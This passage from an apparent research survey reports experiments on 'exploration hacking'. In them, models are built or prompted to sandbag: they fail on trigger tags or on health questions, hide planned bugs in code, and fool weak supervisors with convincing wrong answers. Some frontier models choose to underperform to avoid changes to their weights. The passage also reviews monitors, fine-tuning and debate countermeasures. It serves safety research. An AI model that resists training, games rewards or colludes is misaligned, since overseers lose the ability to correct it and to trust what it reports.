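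A further experiment gave the model a search tool for the biology questions and used a tag in the prompt as the trigger. When the model saw the tag, it searched for vague terms instead of the specific facts it needed. Under reinforcement learning, it got better at untagged questions and worse at tagged ones, although the reward favoured right answers in both cases. The model also received a smaller reward for using the tool, and it learned to use it more. An overseer who looked only at tool use would have thought training was working.

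Resisting training was harder on the programming tasks than on multiple-choice questions, because each program is scored on several tests. Eight faulty programs may all fail overall, but if some pass two tests out of five and others pass none, their rewards differ and training can favour the better ones. Partial credit therefore helps honest models learn and makes it harder for a model to avoid learning.

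Varied wording does not guarantee exploration, however. The altered programming model produced more varied text than the original, both within an answer and between answers to the same question. UK AISI's agenda includes the question of whether an entropy bonus, an extra reward for unpredictable output, could prevent exploration hacking. This result suggests that the bonus could fail because a model might get it by giving many different wrong answers.

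### Detecting the resistance and undoing it

One of the three countermeasures Jang and colleagues tried on their models was a monitor, a language model (GPT-5 mini) that rated how suspicious each answer looked. They compared the exploration hackers with smaller, honest Qwen models that got similar scores. The monitor reliably separated the two groups even when it saw only the final program and a short justification. It also worked when it could read the model's reasoning.

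The monitor's instructions mattered more on the biology questions. A monitor that saw only searches and answers could also tell the groups apart there when it had detailed guidance on what to look for, but it could not do so reliably with minimal guidance. The failures in these experiments may also have been easier to spot than Cedar's in the auditing game, because Cedar imitated a weaker model's mistakes, whereas the programming model put planned errors in otherwise competent code.

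On the programming tasks, moderate weight noise temporarily raised the model's accuracy when the trigger was present, while accuracy without the trigger only fell. On the biology questions, noise never produced such a gain, but accuracy collapsed at a lower noise level with the trigger than without it. Jang and colleagues count both results as successful detection, but an overseer looking only for an improvement would have missed the second.

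They also had an advantage that an overseer normally wouldn't. They added noise only to the adapter, a small set of extra weights that carries what the model learned in fine-tuning, including, in these models, the tendency to fail. If a prover developed such a tendency during its main training, the overseer wouldn't know which weights to disturb.

Fine-tuning on correct examples worked much better than reinforcement learning, because the model doesn't have to find the right answers itself. On the biology questions with the search tool, the researchers used 2,560 examples, half of them with the tag. After ten steps, accuracy on tagged questions rose from 80% to 98%. On a separate virology test, the model reached the original model's level within 60 steps.

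For the programming tasks, the examples came from a trusted model less than a third of the size. The researchers kept the better half of its solutions, about 5,000. The weakly trained model recovered within about 80 steps and the strongly trained one within about 100. Both then did as well with the trigger as without it, although reinforcement learning had failed on the strongly trained one. This fits the finding in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training on examples exposed hidden ability more reliably than new prompts did.

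The set-up was favourable in some ways. The trusted model came from the same family, so its style of reasoning was similar, and it was good enough to supply thousands of useful solutions. A much weaker model might solve only 5% of the problems. The trusted model also wrote good code even when the trigger was present, so the researchers could include the trigger in the examples without knowing what it was. An overseer with no examples from the situations where a prover fails would find this harder.

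Jang and colleagues call these results "encouraging but expected". Their models reason openly about failing on purpose, which makes them easy to monitor. Narrow fine-tuning may also have produced a tendency that further training can easily remove. The researchers tested only one family of models and one implementation of GRPO. A larger model that developed the behaviour by itself and kept it out of its written reasoning might be harder to catch and to retrain.

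### Whether ordinary models would do it

To resist training without being built to do so, a model would have to realise that it is in training, be inclined to think strategically about it, work out a plan, act on the plan and keep doing so as its weights change. Jang and colleagues tested the middle three of these steps in frontier models, with help that ranged from telling the models they were undergoing reinforcement learning to explicitly suggesting that they underperform to preserve their values. The tests involved no training, so they didn't show whether any model could have kept resisting as its weights changed.

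On the WMDP biology questions, a language model judge classified each response by its stated reasoning. It counted a response as exploration hacking only if the model failed in order to avoid a change to its weights. If the model failed because the content was harmful, the judge counted the response as sandbagging. Averaged over 11 models, exploration hacking made up 0.2% of responses with minimal help and 7.1% with the most. Gemini 3.0 Pro had the largest fall in accuracy, at 58 percentage points. Since the version with the most help told the models to underperform, these falls may partly reflect obedience.

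Models acted on the information more often when they came across it themselves. In another experiment, 12 models got a neutral prompt and could read files that described the training. Exploration hacking occurred in 17.9% of trials when the files contained minimal information and 23.3% when they contained the most. Some models thought about the strategy without adopting it. In the trials with the most information, Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned strategically 45% of the time but acted on it only 5%.

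Jang and colleagues still conclude that current models have little natural tendency towards exploration hacking, but the rates differed widely between models. When the files contained minimal information, Claude Sonnet 4 engaged in exploration hacking in 16 of its 20 trials, which was more than a third of all cases in that condition. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged the responses. The files were written to make the training and its consequences plain, so the rate in ordinary training could be much lower. Developers have since released more capable models.

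### Countermeasures and what they assume

Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* proposes ways to make a model explore even if it tries to avoid exploring. The simplest is to first train it to imitate excellent human work on the same tasks. Reinforcement learning then starts from at least that level, so the model can hold back only strategies better than those in the human examples. This assumes that people can do the tasks well and have time to produce the examples. It doesn't directly prevent the model from hiding abilities beyond those of the people who wrote the examples.

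Complete examples are hard for people to write for some tasks, such as producing thousands of words of reasoning in the style of a reasoning model. Overseers could instead rate each part of a task separately, or correct individual actions and train the model on the corrected version. If a model designs a sound experiment but chooses a useless control group, a researcher could replace that one choice, provided they understand the work well enough to see the problem. Redwood Research also says it is unclear how good human examples would have to be to force a model to explore.

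A third proposal is to train several different AIs together and have all of them learn from the best answer any of them finds. If five models each avoid a good strategy in 90% of attempts, independently of one another, at least one will try it about 41% of the time. If they all follow the same rule about what to avoid, adding models makes no difference. The method therefore requires models that have different aims or habits and can't coordinate, and an overseer that can recognise the best answer.

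Randomly disturbing a model's internal activity during training might also make it try things it would otherwise avoid. This assumes that precise avoidance is more fragile than the ability it hides. Redwood Research reports that the method didn't help in earlier work but thinks it might be made to work. Noise had opposite effects in the experiments by Jang and colleagues, which suggests that the method can't be relied on yet.

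Overseers can train debate critics on flaws that people planted or already know about, but this doesn't directly teach the critics to reveal flaws that no human would have found.

When a model slips and uses a strategy it was withholding, training on that strategy may also make it less inclined to withhold others. It would then try more of them, and each success would further weaken its tendency to withhold. Redwood Research calls this a cascade. To resist a cascade, a model would have to give up some strategies under pressure while still avoiding the rest. A group of models would have to agree again, after every slip, on which strategies to avoid. If cascades are strong, a few good examples could lead a model to reveal abilities that no human could have demonstrated.

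The evidence for cascades is mixed. In Redwood Research's earlier experiments with models that performed well only when given a password, training on examples usually restored performance, even on tasks unlike those in the examples. Reinforcement learning also worked with a reasonable number of attempts, but it needed too many to suggest a rapid cascade. In another experiment, the researchers trained a strong model on a few mediocre examples. If this had weakened the model's general tendency to fail, it should have done better than the examples, but any such effect was small and inconsistent. These models probably didn't understand that they were sandbagging, and a model that did might respond differently.

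Several of these measures could become less effective if future models reasoned in internal activity that people couldn't read, instead of in words. Developers couldn't simply train such a model on human-written reasoning, but they could still rate its actions and might be able to train it to summarise its intermediate conclusions.

### When the supervisor is weaker than the prover

In oversight, people often have neither excellent examples nor a reliable way to score answers. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tested whether training could still remove sandbagging when the supervisors were much weaker than the model. Its red team built a model that sandbagged on mathematics, science and programming problems. The blue team tried to restore the model's performance using examples and scores from weaker models.

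Reinforcement learning alone almost always led to reward hacking. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*, the model learned to write convincing wrong answers that fooled the supervisor, so the reward rose while accuracy did not. An overseer without independent checks would think that training had succeeded, whereas in complete under-exploration the reward curve stays flat. The blue team also tried reinforcement learning on ten problems with verified answers. This prevented the model from earning reward by fooling the supervisor, but training failed because the model never tried the right answers.

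Fine-tuning on those ten verified answers, by contrast, restored 83% to 99% of performance. Without verified answers, the most reliable method was to fine-tune the model on the weak supervisor's solutions and then use reinforcement learning. Although many of those solutions were poor, fine-tuning on them disrupted the model's habit of failing, and it then produced correct answers that reinforcement learning could reward. The Decoder reports that this combination restored 88% to 99% of performance, including with a very weak supervisor. In mathematics, fine-tuning on that supervisor's solutions without reinforcement learning restored only 40%.

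The model sandbagged when its system prompt told it to, so some of the recovery could have come from making it less obedient to instructions, as in *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning*. The tasks were also short, and a long research project would give a prover many more places to hide a deliberate mistake.

The method also requires that the model can't tell training from deployment. When the researchers gave it clues about which was which, recovery with the very weak supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs, fine-tuning reduced sandbagging, but the reinforcement learning that followed partly brought it back, as the model learned to answer correctly in training and fail in deployment. An overseer who watched such a prover only during training would see its errors disappear, as random errors should.

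## Deliberate failure in debate training

In debate training, the reward comes from a judge that overlooks some errors. A debater that fails on purpose will therefore sometimes get the full reward, which weakens the training signal against deliberate failure. In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues (a different group from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who proved the theorems on debate) tested how much this matters in two experiments. One varied the judge's leniency, and the other used full debates in which a single model played both sides.

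### A judge that forgives some errors

In the first experiment, a model with fixed behaviour answered questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and lied on a random half of them. A critic based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had to agree or disagree with each answer. Brown and colleagues had already trained this critic to accept all of the first model's claims about health while still judging other subjects capably. They then used reinforcement learning to try to undo the habit.

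The experiment included only questions that the critic had answered correctly when asked directly. If the critic then accepted a false answer about health, it could usually have given the right one, so this filter excludes most honest mistakes. It doesn't exclude all of them, because the researchers tested each question only once and the critic may have guessed some answers correctly.

The critic's reward was 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, with one exception. If it accepted a lie about health, the judge penalised it with probability c and otherwise gave it the full reward. The average reward for accepting such a lie was therefore

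c × 0 + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − c.

This makes 1 − c a kind of error allowance, the share of these errors that the judge lets pass, whatever their cause. With c = 0.3, the judge lets 70% pass. The allowance in the debate safety case instead limits how many errors the agent makes. An overseer may also create the first kind of allowance unintentionally, since a judge that detects only 30% of false claims has c = 0.3 however strict it is meant to be.

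Catching the lie is the best strategy for every value of c above zero, but the critic's expected gain from catching it is only c, compared with 1 under a perfect judge. Suppose the critic responds to the same lie eight times and catches it once. A perfect judge (c = 1) rewards only the response that caught the lie, so training strengthens it. With c = 0.1, the judge rewards each miss with probability 0.9, so there is a 48% chance (0.9^7) that it rewards all seven. All eight responses then get the same reward, and training cannot favour the one that caught the lie.

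At the start of reinforcement learning, the critic caught 8% of the lies about health, compared with 56% for the original model. After 6,380 steps with a perfect judge, it caught 74% and was still improving. A control critic, which had the same training but had not earlier been taught to accept lies, had levelled off near 90% long before then. The gap between the two critics grew steadily as c fell from 1 to 0.1, so leniency helped the failure persist.

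The 74% comes from about 54 test questions, so its margin of error runs from roughly 61% to 84%. Over the last three tests, the share of lies the critic caught rose from 58% to 74%, or about nine more lies. That suggests training would eventually have removed the habit under a perfect judge, but it isn't much evidence about how long this would have taken.

Lowering c reduces the average penalty and also changes the noise in the reward, whose variance, c(1 − c), is largest at c = 0.5. Brown and colleagues think the weaker penalty probably did most of the harm, partly because theoretical work suggests that noise mainly slows learning without changing the final result. They can't confirm this because they didn't test a judge that always gives a reward of exactly 1 − c for accepting a lie. The distinction matters to an overseer choosing a remedy, because averaging many independent verdicts on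 each response would remove the noise but leave the average penalty at c.

The researchers also used two language models as judges, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.3-70B. Training with them went slightly worse than with an artificial judge that caught the same share of lies. This may be because a language model tends to miss the same lies every time, though the researchers didn't test this. Suppose two judges each catch half of all lies, but one misses lies at random and the other always misses the same half. With the first judge, the critic loses half a point on average whenever it accepts a lie. With the second, it can keep accepting the lies that judge misses without losing any points.

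Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. When Zhou trained Qwen3 models through self-play on school mathematics, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the correct share stayed at 20%. Zhou argues that a judge shown an answer scores how plausible it looks, which leaves a stable set of wrong answers for the model to exploit. Brown and colleagues report that a judge with a fixed set of inputs it never penalises also delays the critic's recovery, but they leave the figures to a later publication.

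The critic in this experiment followed a habit that researchers had trained into it, with no goal behind the habit and no plan to protect it. The results therefore show how the judge's leniency protects an existing failure, but not what a strategic critic could achieve by working out which errors the judge forgives and making only those.

### Failing on one topic in a full debate

In the second experiment, Brown and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open-weight model, as both prover and critic. Each stated an answer, argued for it and could change it in later rounds. The judge was either a program with access to the right answer or another Qwen3 model. The debate was zero-sum.

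Earlier training had made the model answer wrongly on every subject. During the debates, it was instructed to keep failing on health questions, about 14% of the training set, and to answer everything else normally. The other subjects were a check on whether the debate training worked. If accuracy didn't recover on any subject, the debate training didn't work at all. If it recovered on every subject except health, something was preventing the training from correcting the health answers.

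The prover's accuracy climbed back towards that of the unaltered model on the other subjects, but recovered much more slowly on health questions. Adding rounds to the debate slowed recovery on all subjects, especially health.

The researchers first suspected that the two debaters were colluding by agreeing on the wrong answer and steering the judge towards it, with each extra round giving them another chance. But the debaters agreed less often on health questions than on other subjects. This is evidence against collusion through agreement, though two debaters could also collude by arguing over something trivial. The debaters were also bad at deliberately failing, often revealing why they had chosen a wrong answer. Debates in which they did so tended to earn them lower rewards. On health questions, the answer they had been instructed to give was more strongly associated with a penalty than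 other wrong answers were.

Another possible cause was that a debater gets only one reward at the end of a long debate, so it is hard to determine during training which step led to that reward. That could explain why longer debates slowed learning in general, but perhaps not why they slowed it so much more on health.

What settled the matter, in the researchers' view, was changing the mix of training questions:

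| Share of health questions in training | Model told to fail on health | Model not told to fail |
|---|---|---|
| About 14% | Health recovers much more slowly than other subjects | All subjects recover quickly |
| 50% | Health and other subjects recover at the same rate | All subjects recover quickly |
| None | Health barely improves | All subjects recover quickly |

When the model was not instructed to fail, practice on other subjects improved its answers on health almost as much as practice on health itself. The instruction nearly eliminated this transfer, an effect Brown and colleagues call generalisation splitting. Their explanation is that the model begins a health question by thinking about how to fail, which it never did when training on other subjects. Because the rest of its reasoning follows from those thoughts, what it learned from the other subjects about answering correctly doesn't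 carry over.

The split didn't appear when the researchers had the debaters write a haiku before answering health questions, so merely doing something different on those questions wasn't enough to cause it. They suspect the extra thought has to bear on the answer. They also see a resemblance to models with a hidden trigger, which can keep their unwanted behaviour through safety training that never includes the trigger.

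Lost transfer matters more for rarer topics. The experiment ran for 256 steps of 128 debates, a total of 32,768, of which about 4,600 concerned health. If nothing carries over from other subjects, health gets only about one sixth as much useful practice as those subjects combined. A topic that made up 1% of the questions would get about 330 debates.

This makes it harder to use training to test for deliberate failure. The debaters in this experiment were trying to fail, but they had no effective plan for resisting training. The failure persisted even though judges noticed and penalised it. An overseer who saw only the slow recovery could easily think the debaters were far more skilled than they were.

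Missing transfer between topics could be a warning sign, since it appeared only when the model had instructions to fail. But an honest model may also learn nothing about medicine from practising law if the two require different knowledge. An overseer could compare the prover with an honest model, or raise the share of questions on the suspect topic and see whether the errors fall. Raising the share worked in the experiment because the researchers had chosen the topic, but they don't consider it realistic for an overseer who doesn't know where a prover is failing.

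Both experiments used fairly small models and multiple-choice questions, whereas debate is meant for problems that a judge can't solve, such as long research projects. Each also tested only one way of making a model fail, and neither tried a realistic countermeasure, so simple measures might have overcome the resistance. Brown and colleagues add that generalisation splitting may not be the best explanation of their results. They still think that weak judges and long debates could make exploration hacking a more serious problem in debate than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

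### Where training can break down

A companion post by Brown, Kirch and colleagues divides the way reinforcement learning removes an unwanted behaviour into five stages. The behaviour can survive if any one of them fails. Applied to the health questions, the stages look like this:

| Stage | What has to happen | What happened with the health questions | What an overseer could change |
|---|---|---|---|
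| Opportunity | Training includes questions that bring out the behaviour | About 14% of questions did | Add questions on suspect topics |
| Slip | The model sometimes departs from the behaviour or does it badly | The debaters often gave themselves away | Vary the prompts, or first train on correct examples |
| Reward | The slip changes the reward | Judges penalised the clumsy failures | Use a stronger judge, or several whose errors are unrelated |
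| Update | The change in reward alters the model | The debaters followed the instruction less over time | Use larger groups of answers or train for longer |
| Generalisation | The change carries over to other questions | Almost nothing carried over between health and other subjects | Reword questions, or balance the topics |

The researchers reached their diagnosis by ruling out the earlier stages one by one. To test the reward stage, they had a language model label features of many debates without telling it about the instruction to fail, then checked which features were associated with low rewards.

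Brown and colleagues count any unwanted behaviour that preserves itself through training as exploration hacking, whether or not the model has a strategy. Ordinary flaws in the training set-up can stop training from removing the behaviour, and so can a model that understands the process. This broad definition suits an overseer who only wants to remove an error, but it doesn't help one who needs to know whether the error was deliberate, because an unintended blind spot on a rare topic could survive for the same reason as sabotage.

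If the judge catches only clumsy failures, the model may learn from the second-stage penalties to fail more subtly instead of less often. A drop in detected failures could result from either.

The framework also suggests that collusion between copies of a model is fragile. Copies can easily agree to ignore each other's flaws, but a critic that breaks the agreement earns a reward for exposing a flaw. Brown and colleagues therefore expect collusion to last only if the debaters almost never break the agreement or if something like generalisation splitting protects it.

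### A case where debate training removed the failure

Researchers at Google DeepMind got a more encouraging result in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In some runs, they told the prover to give wrong final answers. It did so at first, and sometimes mentioned the instruction in its reply. Later in training, it ignored the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as in ordinary debates.

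In further runs, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. They also told the critic to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. The prover's accuracy again recovered almost fully, because wrong answers tended to lose and training therefore removed its deliberate failure. But the critic kept inventing errors in correct solutions, and the judge often believed it. The critic is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution, so these false claims often earned it a reward, and training did not remove them.

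The DeepMind researchers told the prover to fail on every problem, while Brown and colleagues told theirs to fail on one topic. That may explain why the results differ. In the DeepMind study, training could correct the behaviour on any problem, so the correction did not have to transfer from one group of questions to another. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two studies also used different models, tasks and training methods. The DeepMind researchers describe an instruction to fail as a fairly mild test, and they leave the study of models that have learned to misbehave for later work.

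The studies also differ on whether longer debates help. DeepMind's weakened judge did better when the prover could answer the critic's objections, while the ordinary judge gained nothing from the extra turn. Brown and colleagues found that training removed an instructed failure more slowly when debates had extra rounds. An overseer who lengthens debates to help the judge should check separately whether training still corrects errors on rare topics.

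According to a post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, even in theory debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try as hard as they can to win. DeepMind plans to begin with models that aren't yet misaligned enough to collude and to train them in a way that keeps them from colluding later. An overseer working with a model that might already have its own aims would need evidence that the model is trying to win.

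### What an exploration guarantee would show

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues requires debate training to reach an approximate global equilibrium, and it relies on exploration guarantees to show this. A training curve that has levelled off shows only that the debaters have reached a local equilibrium, where small changes in how they play bring no gain. Buhl and colleagues guess that exploration hacking is the main reason the two might differ, though they call this mostly a hunch. Training could also get stuck without the debaters deliberately failing.

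The first experiment by Brown and colleagues suggests how such a guarantee would limit deliberate errors. Suppose a debater fails on purpose on a share f of questions, each failure costs it c in average reward, and the guarantee shows that it is passing up at most η per question. Then

f × c ≤ η, so f ≤ η/c.

With η = 0.01 and a perfect judge, at most 1% of answers can be deliberate failures. With the same η and c = 0.1, the limit is 10%. If some failures don't reduce the debater's reward, the guarantee doesn't limit them. This is why Buhl and colleagues say that exploration guarantees are much more useful when the overseer can trust the reward.

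They wrote in 2025 that they didn't know how to get a robust guarantee and expected to need new methods for looking inside the model. They offered six early ideas.

Buhl and colleagues proposed, but did not test, training a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. If it predicted almost none on security questions, the prover's remaining errors there would probably be beyond its ability to fix, or of a kind that the reward doesn't penalise. However, if the predictor learned only from the prover's own record, it might never learn about good strategies that the prover had avoided.

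To detect deliberate failure, overseers can already compare the prover's answers with the best of many answers from a trusted model, a check that can also reveal a plateau that comes too early. However, this reveals little about a prover that is better than every trusted model. In a debate, the overseer would also have to sample many critiques of each answer, because an answer is only as good as its defence against the best objection. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* cites an experiment that used repeated sampling as a stand-in for debate training that takes less compute. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

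A third proposal would use a formal explanation of the model's internal workings to judge why a debater stopped improving in training. This could in principle distinguish a debater that has reached its best play from one that has left good strategies untried, which none of the behavioural tests can do directly. The explanation would be a heuristic argument, which makes reasonable assumptions where a full proof is out of reach. For example, it might assume that two quantities are unrelated unless there is evidence that they are related. Making such arguments precise enough for a computer to check is on UK AISI's list of open problems.

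Perturbation analysis looks for extra training data that would raise the reward far more than expected. The method comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn, and uses the structure of the weights to estimate how the model would respond to small changes in its data. In the auditing game, one correct example was enough to expose Cedar, and perturbation analysis might reveal that such an example exists before anyone has found it. UK AISI lists a closely related use of the method among its open problems. A positive result would still need interpretation, because extra health questions in the self-play experiment also raised the reward far more than expected, even though the debaters had no effective strategy for resisting training.

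Model organisms, which here are models built to resist training, have produced the most evidence so far. Researchers could use them to argue that exploration hacking is unlikely in the model being trained, for example by showing that methods that force a model to explore reliably defeat it in models built to resist. Jang and colleagues provide partial support, having found that training on correct examples restored performance that reinforcement learning sometimes could not. The evidence is weaker for debate, where Brown and colleagues found persistent failures but tested no realistic way of removing them. Researchers would also have to show that the models built to fail resemble the one in use.

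### Training one debater against a fixed opponent

The sixth idea is to stop training the prover but keep training the critic against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, Buhl and colleagues would count this as evidence that the prover wasn't exploration hacking. Suppose a prover wins 80% of its debates. If it still wins 78% after the critic has had much more training, its success probably didn't depend on a weak critic. A drop to 50% would mean the critic had been missing effective objections.

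Taken alone, this test can overlook a prover that loses on purpose. If the prover already loses every debate about security, further training of the critic can't reduce its reward there. To find out whether the prover could have won, the overseer would also have to fix the critic and train the prover. But the prover can avoid winning strategies in that training too, so the original problem returns. Similarly, in the first version of the test, a critic that never tries its best objections will leave the prover's reward unchanged.

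In the DeepMind study, researchers set provers and critics from slightly different points in training against each other. Critics showed no clear improvement after about 25% of training, and provers showed none after about 40%. There was also no clear sign that the two sides were cycling through the same strategies. This is useful evidence that training had stabilized, but every opponent came from the same training run, so these checks could not reveal a strategy that no version of the model had tried.

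In another experiment, the researchers kept the prover fixed and trained only the critic, using the correct answers. The critic learned to sort solutions into right and wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or inconsistent. So a prover's reward can hold steady even when the critic can recognise the prover's errors.

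A fall in the prover's reward can also be misleading. In DeepMind's early runs, critics without a word limit wrote longer and longer objections and eventually won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but may leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error. An overseer who runs the test should therefore independently check a sample of the critic's new objections to see whether they identify real flaws.

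### Letting debaters improve on an answer

An overseer could change the debate rules to make holding back a worse strategy for debaters, rather than look for evidence that they are doing it. UK AISI has asked researchers to find a debate protocol that prevents exploration hacking and to prove that it works. AISI suggests the protocol might let debaters extend answers that are correct but not the best possible.

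Suppose a prover knows of five security holes in a program and reports three. Everything in its report is true, so a critic that can attack only false claims has nothing to attack. Under the new rule, the critic could earn a reward by adding a fourth hole, and the prover would lose by leaving it out. The overseer wouldn't need to know whether the prover had overlooked the hole or hidden it. If one model played both sides, rewarding the critic's addition would also reinforce the fuller answer in the weights that produced the incomplete one.

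Two copies that both wanted the hole to stay open could still keep quiet about it, but each would be giving up a reward, and a single slip by either would give training something to reinforce. The rule would also give the judge the added work of telling real improvements from padding. DeepMind's critics learned to complain about ambiguous wording in the problems, which sometimes earned them part of the reward, and a critic rewarded for additions might learn to supply trivial ones.
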